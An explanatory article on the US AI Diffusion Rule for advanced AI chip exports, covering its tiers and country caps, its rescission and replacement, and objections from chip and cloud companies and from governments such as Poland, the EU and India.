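# Industry and foreign opposition to the US AI Diffusion Rule

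## What the rule required and what became of it

The AI Diffusion Rule was a United States export regulation that would have required a government licence to ship advanced AI chips almost anywhere and capped how many of them most countries could buy. The Biden administration issued it in January 2025, in its last week in office, as the "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion". Chip makers, cloud companies and several foreign governments protested, while a number of security analysts and the AI company Anthropic defended it. The two sides disagreed most about whether limiting sales to third countries would have kept China from obtaining American chips or led buyers in those countries to turn to Chinese suppliers. The Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule, and it removed most of the text from the regulations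 in November 2026.

### Chip controls before 2025

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces American export controls. It keeps a list of controlled goods and decides which need a licence for which destinations. AI chips are processors that carry out huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel, which is most of what training and running an AI model involves. Developers link thousands of them together in data centres. The usual point of comparison in this debate is the H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia.

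In October 2022 BIS began requiring licences to export the most powerful of these chips to China. A year later BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended those controls to more chips and more countries, including the Gulf states. Since November 2023 exporters have also needed a licence to sell to a Chinese-owned company anywhere in the world, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig explains in *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026).

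Most other sales needed no American licence. A buyer in Malaysia or Brazil with no Chinese parent could order any number of H100s, which left room for diversion, the movement of chips from a permitted buyer to a prohibited one. The controls also did not cover renting. BIS had held since 2009 that giving a customer remote access to computing power was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore use a foreign cloud provider to access chips it could not buy.

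### A licence for every destination, and three tiers

By default, the Diffusion Rule required exporters to get a licence to send a covered chip "to or within any destination worldwide" (BIS, 2025). This included chips made in foreign factories that relied on American technology. BIS measures a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. According to *The Parting Blow*, a briefing by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, the requirement covered chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if their performance was high enough relative to their silicon area.

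BIS handled each application according to where the buyer was and where its ultimate parent company had its headquarters. The rule sorted countries into three groups, which commentators soon called tiers.

Tier one comprised the United States and 18 allies. Twelve were in Europe: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Spain, Italy, Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland. The other six were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. A company based in a tier-one country could buy chips for use anywhere in tier one without a licence. It had to sign a one-time certificate promising not to pass the chips to outsiders or rent them to outsiders for training the most advanced models.

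Tier three consisted of Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. BIS would presumptively deny licence applications for exports to these places. The presumption also applied to companies from these places when they operated abroad, so the rule treated a Chinese-owned data centre in Spain as Chinese.

Every other country was in tier two, including Poland, Switzerland, Israel, India, Singapore and Brazil. BIS would presume approval for buyers there until their country reached its cap, and refuse them after that. Each application had to include a purchase order, and a licence would generally last one year, whereas most export licences last four.

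### The country cap in numbers

The rule capped each tier-two country, whatever its size, at 790 million TPP (total processing performance) in total from 2025 through 2027. Chips shipped before 2025 did not count towards the cap. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. The cap was therefore equivalent to about 49,900 H100s.

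The B200, from Nvidia's following generation, performs about 4,500 trillion such operations per second and so has a TPP of 36,000. The same cap allowed about 21,900 of them, which match 49,900 H100s on this measure. Because the cap counted performance and not units, a country at its cap would have the same computing power with either chip. An American company that replaced 50,000 H100s with 50,000 B200s would more than double its computing power, while a country at its cap could not add any until BIS set a new one. BIS planned to review the allocations every year for the period after 2027, but it named no figures in advance.

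A government that gave the United States assurances in a formal agreement could raise its country's cap by up to 100 per cent. When BIS issued the rule, it had not yet put any country on the list for the higher allocation.

### Routes outside the cap

Buyers in tier two had other ways to get chips, and some allowed far more chips than the cap did. The low-volume exception let each buyer outside tier three receive up to 26,900,000 TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. BIS counted only licensed chips towards the country cap, so these orders used none of it. To stop one company from splitting a large order among subsidiaries, the rule applied the limit to the ultimate parent that owned the chips. The buyer had to certify that it was within the limit, and the exporter had to send BIS a copy of the certification.

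Large data centre operators could instead apply to BIS for advance approval as validated end users, which need no licence for each shipment. One of the two kinds, universal status, was open only to companies based in tier one, and a single approval covered data centres anywhere outside tier three. In exchange, the company could place no more than 25 per cent of its total AI computing power outside tier one, and no more than 7 per cent in any single country there. An American company also had to keep at least half of its total in the United States. An American cloud provider that owned the equivalent of a million H100s would therefore have had to keep at least 500,000 at home and could have placed at most 250,000 in tier two, with no more than 70,000 in any one tier-two country.

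National status was open to companies based anywhere except tier three, but a company from tier two could get it only if its government had an arrangement with the United States. Each approval covered only one country, and the limit per company in each country rose from 633 million TPP at the start of 2025 to 5.064 billion in 2027.

| Route into a tier-two country | Limit in TPP | In H100s | In B200s |
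|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary licences, whole country, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 49,900 | 21,900 |
| The same, with a full government agreement | 1,580 million | 99,800 | 43,900 |
| Low-volume exception, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 750 |
| National validated end user, per company, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 | 17,600 |
| National validated end user, per company, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 | 140,700 |

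BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) confirmed that chips sent to validated end users of either kind did not count toward the country cap. By 2027, a single approved company could therefore have installed more than six times as much in a country as all its ordinary licence holders combined. The cap was a strict limit for buyers who could not or would not go through vetting, but it mainly pushed other buyers to apply for validation.

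To pass the vetting, data centres had to meet FedRAMP High, the strictest American standard for cloud services that handle unclassified government data. Server areas could have no windows, and each site needed either roving guards around the clock or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. Operators had to screen staff, report their chip inventory to BIS twice a year, and have no ties to the armed forces or intelligence services of tier-three countries. Applicants for national status had to explain how they would verify that the chips had not left the country, for example by timing signals to nearby secure servers. They also had to show that they no longer depended on advanced chips or networking equipment from companies based in tier-three countries, such as China's Huawei.

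### Model weights

The rule was also the first export rule to control the weights of the most capable AI models. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run the model without its developer. Exporters would have needed a licence to send these weights to any country, and BIS would by default have denied licences for recipients based outside tier one. The control extended to models that foreign companies trained abroad on American chips.

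The rule did not control published model weights. It also exempted any model trained with less computing power than it would take to match the best published model, so the threshold would have risen as freely available models improved. A cloud company that rented out computing power for training a controlled model had to treat a customer from outside tier one as a warning sign and ask whether the customer planned to take the weights abroad.

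### The government's reasons

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) gave the official case for the rule. Government experts had concluded that AI models, as they improved, would let hostile actors do serious harm. BIS cited an intelligence assessment that the technology could serve advanced military uses, support offensive cyber operations, assist mass surveillance, and make it easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction. The same experts expected large economic and social benefits when trustworthy operators ran the models under secure conditions. BIS therefore combined a worldwide licence requirement with exceptions for buyers who accepted security terms. It said this would spread the technology through "secure ecosystems" and prevent unchecked growth in the number of the largest chip clusters. The three-year schedule of caps was meant to let companies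 plan.

### From release to rescission

Companies had known of drafts since December 2024. BIS released the rule on 13 January 2025 and published it two days later as an interim final rule, which takes legal effect before the agency considers public comments. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply, and data centre operators had until January 2026 to meet the main security standards. BIS (2025) logged 67 public comments. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025) advised clients at the end of January to start preparing, reasoning that the concerns behind the rule would continue to motivate officials under President Trump.

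On 13 May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, not enforce it in the meantime, and issue a replacement later. Its press release called the policy "ill-conceived and counterproductive". The same day, BIS warned companies that using certain Chinese AI chips, including Huawei's Ascend series, could violate American export controls, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reported.

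Because a press release cannot repeal a regulation, the text stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for another year and a half. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rescission was only a plan. But it found that the decision not to enforce the regulation was final and itself counted as a rule, which the department had to submit to Congress.

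The gap between the Diffusion Rule's text and its enforcement caused confusion on at least one point. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*, the rule had moved an older requirement, a licence to export the most powerful chips to Chinese-owned companies abroad, out of its original section of the regulations. If BIS was not enforcing the rule, an exporter might wonder whether that requirement had lapsed too. BIS said on 31 May 2026 that it still applied.

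By then BIS had already withdrawn one attempt at a replacement. On 26 February 2026 it sent a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House office that reviews regulations, and on 13 March that office announced the withdrawal, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The government's spring 2025 regulatory agenda had described the project as a partial rescission of the Diffusion Rule, with a "more streamlined framework" to follow.

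### The November 2026 rule

BIS formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. In its announcement, BIS (2026) credited the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. The new rule abolished the worldwide licence requirement and, with it, the country caps, which were a policy for deciding on those licences. It also ended the control on model weights and several licence exceptions.

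The older requirements came back for China and the other countries that had needed licences before 2025. BIS then added five former tier-two countries where it saw a high risk of diversion: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Commerce Secretary can add more after consulting other senior officials. Chips for companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt in the five countries if the exporter reports the shipments. The Diffusion Rule had offered universal status to companies from all 18 allies as well as to American ones, but under the 2026 text a Japanese cloud provider building in Malaysia needs a licence that an American one does not.

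The new rule also restricts chip rental, which the Diffusion Rule had limited mainly when it was used to train the most advanced models. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that supplies more than 12,000,000 TPP, about 760 H100s, to companies based in China or another tier-three country. Data centres that already provided such access have 90 days to obtain a licence. BIS exempted the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

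Two parts of the Diffusion Rule survived, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). One is a licence exception that lets private companies outside tier three receive controlled chips and related technology to develop, make or store chips for customers elsewhere. The other gives the United States worldwide jurisdiction over advanced chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so BIS can apply its controls to chips that have never been in the United States.

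## Why Nvidia, Oracle and other companies opposed it

Nvidia supplies most of the world's AI chips, and Oracle rents them out from data centres in many countries. Oracle began attacking the rule while it was still a draft, Nvidia joined in the day BIS released it, and trade groups and other technology companies followed. Their shared complaints were that BIS had not consulted them and that the rule would make American companies lose business abroad. Their other objections depended a good deal on how much the limits would affect them. Some of their factual claims matched an earlier draft better than the published rule.

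### Nvidia's statement

Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice president of government affairs, criticized the rule in a statement on Nvidia's blog on 13 January 2025. He wrote that officials had drafted it "in secret and without proper legislative review" and that it would control technology already found in ordinary gaming PCs. He argued that the rule would do nothing for American security and that the government was trying to rig the market.

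The charge of secrecy was partly fair. BIS wrote that it had spent the previous year working with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State and with the intelligence agencies. It also mentioned "technical experts" but named no company. The complaint about legislative review was weaker. Congress does not vote on export regulations before an agency issues them, and BIS was acting under the Export Control Reform Act, which Congress passed in 2018.

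Finkle's point about gaming PCs was accurate about which chips were controlled but misleading about the effect on sellers. Some gaming cards, including Nvidia's RTX 4090, were powerful enough to fall under the controls, according to *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, a breakdown by Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) for the research firm SemiAnalysis. But outside tier three, BIS exempted chips that were neither designed nor marketed for data centres. A distributor could have shipped RTX 4090s to Poland or Brazil without getting a licence, notifying BIS or using any of the country cap. The 2023 controls already restricted the card in China.

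The only evidence Finkle offered on security was that the technology was widely available. Patel and colleagues criticised much of the rule, but they expected worldwide licensing to make illicit re-exports much harder. They were closer to Finkle's view that the rule rigged markets, because they thought its limits favoured a few large American cloud companies.

A week before Trump returned to office, Finkle twice praised his first administration. *Nvidia lashes out at Biden's last-minute export controls on AI chips* (Goldman, 2025) pointed out that this was unusual for Nvidia. The company had usually left policy arguments to trade associations, and it spent only $90,000 on lobbying in Washington in 2022. In December 2024, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had declined to criticise new controls on chipmaking equipment.

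Oracle warned that buyers would turn to Huawei, an argument that later dominated the debate. Finkle mentioned China only to dismiss the idea that the rule was an "anti-China" measure, and never named Chinese suppliers as its beneficiaries.

Nvidia had a lot to lose. Goldman estimated that it held over 80 per cent of the market for graphics processors (GPUs), the chips behind most AI work, and Nvidia was seeking business from Middle Eastern governments that wanted large data centres of their own. Patel and colleagues expected the rule to hurt Nvidia in the medium term because fewer of its chips would reach Chinese users, as the rule intended, and they doubted that Western demand would make up the difference.

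### Oracle's three posts

Ken Glueck, an executive vice president at Oracle, based his first post, *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons*, on a draft of the rule and published it on 19 December 2024. Glueck (2024) argued that country quotas made sense only if buyers had no other supplier. He said customers could make up for weaker GPUs by buying more of them, since GPUs work in large groups, and called this "Mario's Law". Huawei, Tencent and Alibaba could therefore sell cheap, subsidised equipment to buyers limited by the quotas, as he said Huawei had done in African telecommunications. He also mocked the control on model weights, because BIS would restrict a private model but not the identical model once its developer had published it.

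Glueck's second post, *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* (5 January 2025), focused on compliance. He objected that universal validated end users would have to meet FedRAMP High, a standard for government data, in data centres that served banks, hospitals and shops. The standard requires annual outside audits and strict controls on staff and access. Glueck wrote that thousands of commercial data centres did not meet it and had no reason to, and that requiring it would change the economics of building data centres around the world. The published rule kept this requirement.

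A month later, Glueck (2025) went further in *America Last?*, claiming that no data centre abroad could ever comply, because one FedRAMP High control requires data to stay in places under American jurisdiction. The rule's wording was looser, since BIS asked for certification "consistent with the security requirements associated with FedRAMP High". BIS can hardly have meant to require that the data centres be in the United States, because the programme's purpose was to approve data centres abroad, but it did not say that it was waiving that control. Glueck had found an ambiguity that BIS needed to clear up, rather than a ban on data centres abroad.

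Little evidence supports Glueck's best-known figure. In the January post he wrote that the rule had shrunk the global chip market for American companies by 80 per cent and handed it to the Chinese, but he showed no calculation. The published rule could have had that effect directly only if tier-two buyers made up four-fifths of the market and stopped buying American chips altogether. Patel and colleagues, who track individual data centres, found that most existing and planned AI capacity outside China was in tier one, mainly in the United States. They thought total chip shipments might not fall much, because companies would build elsewhere.

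Other parts of Glueck's account were out of date within days, because BIS changed the text before publishing it.

| | Draft, as Glueck described it | Published rule |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted allies | 20, including Poland and Switzerland | 18, without those two |
| Low-volume exception | A cap for each country, shared by all exporters | About 1,700 H100s a year for each buyer |
| Time to comply | 60 days | 120 days |
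| Length | Over 200 pages | 168 pages |

Glueck called the low-volume exception "essentially a null set," arguing that a whole country would have to share a small allowance. The published text instead gave each buyer its own allowance, which did not count toward the country cap. The White House valued the allowance at tens of millions of dollars of chips per buyer, according to Breaking Defense's *White House tries to tighten AI export controls amidst industry outrage*. Glueck's February post on the final rule did not mention the exception.

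In that post, Glueck turned to the limits on universal validated end users, which could place up to 25 per cent of their AI computing power in tier two and up to 7 per cent in any one tier-two country. He divided 25 by 7 and concluded that the rule could in effect shrink 143 countries to "three and a half". The arithmetic is correct, but that is the smallest number of countries in which a company could use up its allowance. The same company could instead have put 1 per cent in each of 25 countries. Glueck also warned that some tier-one allies might get no chips, because an American company had to keep half its total at home and might use another quarter in tier two. But a German or Japanese company could buy chips for its own country without a licence, whatever an American cloud provider did.

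A better objection was that the percentages had no fixed connection to risk. A company with universal status needed about 14,300 H100s worldwide to place 1,000 of them in Malaysia. If it added chips in the United States for video games or office software, it could send more to Malaysia, even though the risk of diversion there had not changed.

### What Oracle wanted instead

Oracle argued for narrower chip controls. In January Glueck accepted that the United States should control two uses of AI abroad: developing weapons of mass destruction and training frontier models that might lead to artificial general intelligence. He proposed that BIS find out where the very large clusters were, who controlled them and who their customers were, and regulate only those clusters. He argued that clusters big enough to train such models draw too much power to hide, and that American cloud companies would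 notice if large numbers of their chips disappeared.

BIS was also targeting large clusters, but it started by requiring a licence for everything and then made exceptions, while Oracle would have left everything unrestricted except a short list. Oracle's version would have cost ordinary cloud businesses much less. Its weakness is that a smuggler can place many modest orders through different companies and combine the chips later. BIS cited reports that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips. The Diffusion Rule had the same weakness. Patel and colleagues called its low-volume exception a loophole and expected shell companies to exploit it.

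### Comments after the fact

The companies were most united in objecting to the procedure, and the record largely supports them. Agencies often publish a proposed rule, take comments and then issue a binding one. BIS took its 67 comments only after issuing the rule, and comments were due on 15 May 2025, the same day exporters had to start complying. Glueck saw no crisis that could not wait 90 days, and he wanted BIS to withdraw the rule and start again with a proposal.

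Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo answered that 120 days was a "very long" comment period and that she hoped the next administration would make full use of it. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Breaking Defense he understood the government had lengthened the period because of industry's concerns. The companies therefore had some influence before publication, through leaks and public protest, even though BIS had not formally consulted them.

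The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members account for more than 99 per cent of the American chip industry by revenue, made the fullest set of objections. Virtualization Review's *Nvidia Blasts Biden AI Move, Lauds Trump Actions* reported that the association had already complained to President Biden in a joint letter with SEMI, which represents makers of chipmaking tools. The association filed its comments on 15 April, a month early, to give the Trump administration time to act on them.

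It objected to the choice of countries, saying BIS had ignored its own established country groups. It counted more than twenty NATO allies in tier two, though the correct number is 19 of NATO's 32 members. It also pointed out that India and Luxembourg had the same cap.

The association expected the caps to distort competition. It thought companies would apply early and for more chips than they needed, partly to shut out rivals, and that a single large cloud provider could use up a country's entire allocation. Patel and colleagues calculated that about 13,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, an investment on the order of $1 billion, would use up that allocation. BIS required a purchase order with each application but accepted orders that depended on the licence being granted, so the requirement would have done little to discourage speculative requests. However, a cloud provider with validated status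 would not have drawn on the cap at all.

A separate BIS rule from the same week presumed that many unfinished chips were destined for data centres. The Semiconductor Industry Association worried that BIS would count the same chips again each time they crossed a border for another stage of production. In its example, a real total processing performance (TPP) of 0.9 million was counted as 2.7 million across several countries' totals. The Diffusion Rule's manufacturing exception should have prevented much of this, because BIS counted only licensed chips. But the association noted that the exception did not cover repair or refurbishment, so companies would still have needed licences for that work.

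The association also expected the low-volume limit to become more restrictive as chips improved. Some members had nearly quadrupled the performance of their products in two years, and an allowance of 1,700 H100s already covered fewer than 500 GB300s. Buyers also could not use the exception for orders through distributors, even when the manufacturer knew who the final customer was. The association doubted that BIS had the staff to run the system. The administration had just cut the agency's budget by 10.5 per cent, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Chip Industry Group Urges BIS to Revisit 'Burdensome' AI Diffusion Rule* (2025).

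### Which cloud companies gained and which lost

The chip makers shared an interest in selling to more countries. Cloud companies also competed with one another, and the rule would have treated some very differently from others.

Patel and colleagues expected Microsoft, Google and Amazon to gain the most. All three were likely to get universal status, and they had so much computing power in the United States that the percentage limits would rarely constrain them. Smaller cloud companies from tier-two countries would have had to compete for chips under the country caps or seek national status. Owners of data centre buildings in places such as Johor in Malaysia risked losing their tenants. Patel and colleagues called the rule "regulatory capture" by the three companies, and the Semiconductor Industry Association warned of a "global oligopoly".

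Oracle was the main American loser. Patel and colleagues found that its plans far exceeded the geographic limits because they put too much capacity in tier two. It would have had to scale back there or build much more in tier one. This helps explain why Oracle protested earlier and more often than its larger rivals, and why Glueck spent so much of his February post on the percentages, though it does not make his arguments wrong.

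Microsoft and Amazon also objected to the rule, although they were among its likely winners. On 27 February 2025, Microsoft's president and Amazon's chief executive both asked the administration to reconsider it, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia Urge Trump to Revise Chip Export Curbs* (2025). Their request was narrower than Oracle's call for complete withdrawal and focused on the caps for friendly countries such as Israel, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which they feared would push those countries towards Chinese competitors.

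Microsoft had its own reason to want looser limits. Patel and colleagues estimated that its planned investments in Malaysia would have brought it to the 7 per cent ceiling, so it could not have taken over much of the business that others had to give up there. Export Compliance Daily also listed Google and OpenAI among the critics. An advantage over competitors apparently did not make up for a ceiling on growth abroad. Glueck had made much the same point when he said "we don't need a ride" in rejecting the argument that the rule protected American cloud companies.

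### After the rescission

Nvidia's share price fell when BIS released the rule and rose on the news that Trump would scrap it. Axios' *Trump to scrap Biden's "AI diffusion rule" Thursday in win for chipmakers* (2025) named the company as a beneficiary. Huang had asked for changes in February, and by July Nvidia was defending the Trump administration's approach. When lawmakers criticised the decision to let Nvidia sell the H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market, a company spokesperson told Semafor (*Trump may not replace Biden-era AI rule*) that the policy promoted American technology leadership and that the government could see every H20 sale to China. Finkle had made a similar argument in January for sales to the rest of the world.

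Oracle shifted its focus from chip sales to chip rentals. In June 2026, Glueck (2026) attacked the Remote Access Security Act in *How we win*. The Senate bill would restrict American companies' sales of cloud services to Chinese customers. He complained that it would stop an American provider from serving a Chinese-owned company in Singapore but let it serve the same company in Shenzhen or Virginia. He also objected that the bill did not specify a type of chip or a computing power threshold. He put the loss at 30 to 45 per cent of the global market, again without showing how he reached the figure.

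He had also become more critical of export controls. In February 2025 he had credited them with holding back China's chip industry. Now he wrote that the American lead in chips and models was a matter of months and that controls designed for scarce goods could not work on AI, though he still wanted to keep the most advanced technology from hostile armed forces and smuggling networks. BIS's rule of November 2026 met one of his objections to the bill, because it restricts rental to Chinese companies only above a set amount of computing power. But it still applies different rules to customers depending on where their parent company is based, the test he had called inconsistent.

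## Why governments in the second tier objected

Poland, the European Commission and the Baltic states objected mainly because BIS had ranked some American allies below others. The cap would not have constrained India's public AI programme or Poland in 2025, and people in both countries worried more about later years. It would have limited chip purchases in the Gulf almost immediately, but the governments of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia made no prominent public protest. If their officials complained, they did so in private. Both countries arranged large chip purchases after the Trump administration dropped the rule.

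### Poland's lost place in tier one

A month before BIS released the rule, the draft still counted Poland and Switzerland among the trusted allies, according to Glueck's list. BIS later dropped both. The other 18 countries on the list are exactly those in the published tier one, which is a good reason to trust it.

Dariusz Standerski, a Polish deputy digital affairs minister, answered a member of parliament's questions about the rule on 9 March 2025. He wrote that his ministry had no information that Washington had consulted Poland before announcing the decision (Standerski, 2025). His superior, Krzysztof Gawkowski, had told reporters in January that the United States had not informed Poland at all, according to the Polish Press Agency's *Poland seeks clarity on US AI chip export restrictions* (2025).

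The protests began on 14 January, the day after BIS released the rule. At the foreign ministry, Polish officials told American embassy staff that being in tier two could make Poland less attractive to investors. They added that tier one contained America's closest allies and that Poland was plainly one of them. The embassy staff could not say why Poland had been left out. On 15 January a deputy foreign minister, Jakub Wiśniewski, raised the matter with the American ambassador, who promised further consultations. The next day, officials from three Polish ministries met Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. The Americans suggested that they might review Poland's position but gave no details.

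Poland held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU at the time and used it to make its complaint a European one. It briefed European digital diplomats on 21 January. A week later its presidency committee approved talking points that called the different treatment of member states a dangerous precedent and urged the Commission to negotiate for the whole EU. Standerski then told two committees of the European Parliament that the ranking was arbitrary. On 6 February Poland and other member states sent the Commission their national positions, and the Commission said it would raise them with the Trump administration. When Standerski wrote to parliament in March, the Polish embassy was still trying to arrange a meeting with the administration, and his ministry was preparing a formal comment for the May deadline.

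The member of parliament, Aleksandra Uznańska-Wiśniewska, had also asked what the ministry was doing to raise Poland's limit from 50,000 chips to 100,000, and what controls it could offer Washington as a guarantee. The rule allowed a higher limit in exchange for such controls. Standerski answered the question about the limit with his list of protests and did not name any controls. Poland was asking for a place in tier one, which a larger cap would not have given it.

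Other Polish leaders objected more plainly to the loss of status. President Andrzej Duda complained that Poland had ended up in a "second basket" of states that Washington trusted less, according to a translation in Small Wars Journal's *Chipping Away a Long-Standing Alliance* (2025). Gawkowski called the decision a bad signal to a loyal ally.

The Poles had grounds for feeling slighted, since Poland hosts American troops and buys large amounts of American weaponry. *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits* (2025), from the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM), explained that the official tests for tier one were strong controls on exports with military uses and policies in line with American ones, and called it questionable that many EU countries, Israel and Switzerland had failed these tests. BIS may have doubted how well Poland enforced its controls,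 but nobody told the Poles so in the meetings Standerski described.

The Trump administration later adopted the complaint. When it announced the end of the rule, the Commerce Department said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status" (quoted in the Takshashila Institution's *What the Repeal of the US AI Diffusion Framework Means for India*).

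### How far Poland was from its cap

Standerski acknowledged in January that Poland was using less than 10 per cent of the new limit. He told Polish radio that the limit would not halt AI development that year or the next but would be a problem in the long term (Notes from Poland, 2025). PISM put Poland's stock at about 5,000 advanced GPUs, most of them in universities and research centres.

The percentage understates how many chips Poland could have imported. Its existing chips did not count towards the cap, so by the end of 2027 it could have added ten times as many as it already had. Three institutions that each ordered the maximum under the low-volume exception could have brought in another 5,100 H100s a year without using any of the cap.

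Poland would probably have run short of money before it reached the cap. Patel and colleagues estimated that filling one country's cap with Nvidia's newest chips would cost around $1 billion. In November 2024 the Polish government announced 1 billion zloty (€235 million) for AI. Gawkowski also promised an AI fund of 4.5 billion zloty (about €1 billion) for 2025, but a leading Polish newspaper pointed out that most of it was EU money already due to be spent and that not all of it was for AI. Poland would have had to put roughly the whole fund into data centres to reach the cap in a single year.

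The worry about later years was more reasonable. PISM judged that 50,000 advanced GPUs would probably be enough to train an effective generative model, but too few for private companies in tier two to build leading models in the long term. It also expected the limits on tier-one companies to slow their construction of data centres in countries like Poland. Both forecasts depend on much faster growth than Poland had paid for so far.

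Standerski also objected that the tiers were unpredictable, whatever the size of the cap. He said the map of tiers was supposed to last until 2027, but a new administration might redraw it completely, which made public procurement and planning difficult in Poland and elsewhere in Europe. A government that orders a supercomputer in stages needs to know whether it can buy the later stages. The US abandoned the rule within four months of that interview.

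### A divided single market

The rule put ten EU members in tier one and 17 in tier two. The European Parliament briefing *US export controls of AI chips* (2025) listed the 17 as the 13 countries that had joined since 2004, plus Austria, Greece, Luxembourg and Portugal. Standerski's letter mistakenly put Luxembourg in tier one.

The Commission objected on the day BIS released the rule. Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, and Maroš Šefčovič, the trade commissioner, argued that unlimited European purchases were in America's economic and security interest. *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* called the EU "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". Virkkunen also telephoned Gina Raimondo, the American commerce secretary, and afterwards told Standerski that discrimination between member states was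 incompatible with the single market and that the EU expected tier-one treatment for all of them.

The single market is meant to let goods and services move between EU countries as freely as within one. Under the rule, a German company could have moved a large shipment of H100s from Berlin to Madrid without a licence, but moving the same chips to Warsaw would have required an American licence or an approved data centre there. This would have given cloud companies a reason to build in Spain rather than Poland that was unrelated to land, power or customers.

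The foreign ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania warned of "artificial divisions in the EU Single Market" and of harm to their national AI industries (Lithuania's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Joint Statement of the Foreign Affairs Ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania*). Members of the European Parliament raised a similar concern with the Commission and debated it on 11 February, without a resolution. The trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2025) added in its comment to BIS that the rule treated NATO allies unequally. It published the comment on 12 May, a day before the Commerce Department announced the rescission.

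The argument was strong on the economics but did not settle the security question. EU countries share export rules, but national authorities enforce them and issue most licences, so BIS had some reason to judge members separately. It would still have had to explain why it treated Portugal and Poland differently from Spain.

Three months after the announcement, the United States treated the EU as a single bloc, with security conditions attached. The European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework on an agreement* (2025), issued on 21 August, said that the EU intended to buy at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips for its computing centres and planned to adopt technology security requirements in line with American ones, to prevent leakage to "destinations of concern". The United States would "endeavour to facilitate such exports once such requirements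 are in place".

According to Export Compliance Daily's *US-EU Trade Framework Includes Export Control, Chip Purchase Commitments* (2025), this suggested that the chips would not leave the United States until the EU had tightened its safeguards. The wording is less strict, and BIS was no longer enforcing the worldwide licence requirement, so European buyers did not need to wait. Šefčovič still accepted the principle, saying the EU had committed to keeping the chips from falling "into the wrong hands" (Bermingham, *EU to curb AI chip flows to China*, 2025).

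Both parts of the deal were tentative. The EU "intends" to buy the chips and "plans" to align its rules. *What the US-EU $40 Billion Chip Deal Means*, an analysis from the transatlantic policy institute CEPA, called both the purchase figure and the security commitments provisional.

### India's plans and its cap

India's government was much quieter. On 16 January unnamed officials said that the commerce and information technology ministries were "evaluating the impact", according to Republic World's *Government Evaluates Impact of US AI Chip Restrictions on India’s AI Vision* (2025). Ashok Chandak, president of the India Electronics and Semiconductor Association, expected little effect in the short term but thought that uncertainty over licences and trade negotiations could hold back large projects.

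Chandak also warned, in remarks published by India Seatrade News, that the limits would "soon become a deterrent". He presented 100,000 chips for 2025, 270,000 for 2026 and 320,000 for 2027 as India's limits for validated end users, but the rule set those limits for each approved company, so several Indian data centre operators could together have imported far more. The Takshashila Institution's *Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000* (2025) made the broader point that India had several ways to import chips outside the country cap. But the most generous one depended on continued negotiation between the Indian and US governments.

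The IndiaAI Mission, the government's main AI programme, was well within the cap at first. It aimed to provide at least 10,000 GPUs through private cloud companies, so Grover (2025), in *How US curbs on AI chip exports can hurt India*, saw no immediate harm. The government told the upper house of parliament, the Rajya Sabha (2025), that technically qualified bidders had offered 18,693 GPUs by February. If all of these had been new H100s imported under ordinary licences, they would have used about 37 per cent of the cap.

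Newer chips would have used up India's cap faster. *The India-U.S. TRUST Initiative* (Chaudhuri and Mohanty, 2025) describes an April 2025 meeting of Indian and American officials, companies and experts. An executive from an American chip company said there that the cap came to only about 17,000 next-generation GPUs, and expected India to exceed it soon. By that figure, the bidders' 18,693 GPUs would have gone slightly over the cap if all of them had been next-generation chips. The executive also feared that American cloud companies with large Indian operations would reach the 7 per cent limit on their computing power in any one country.

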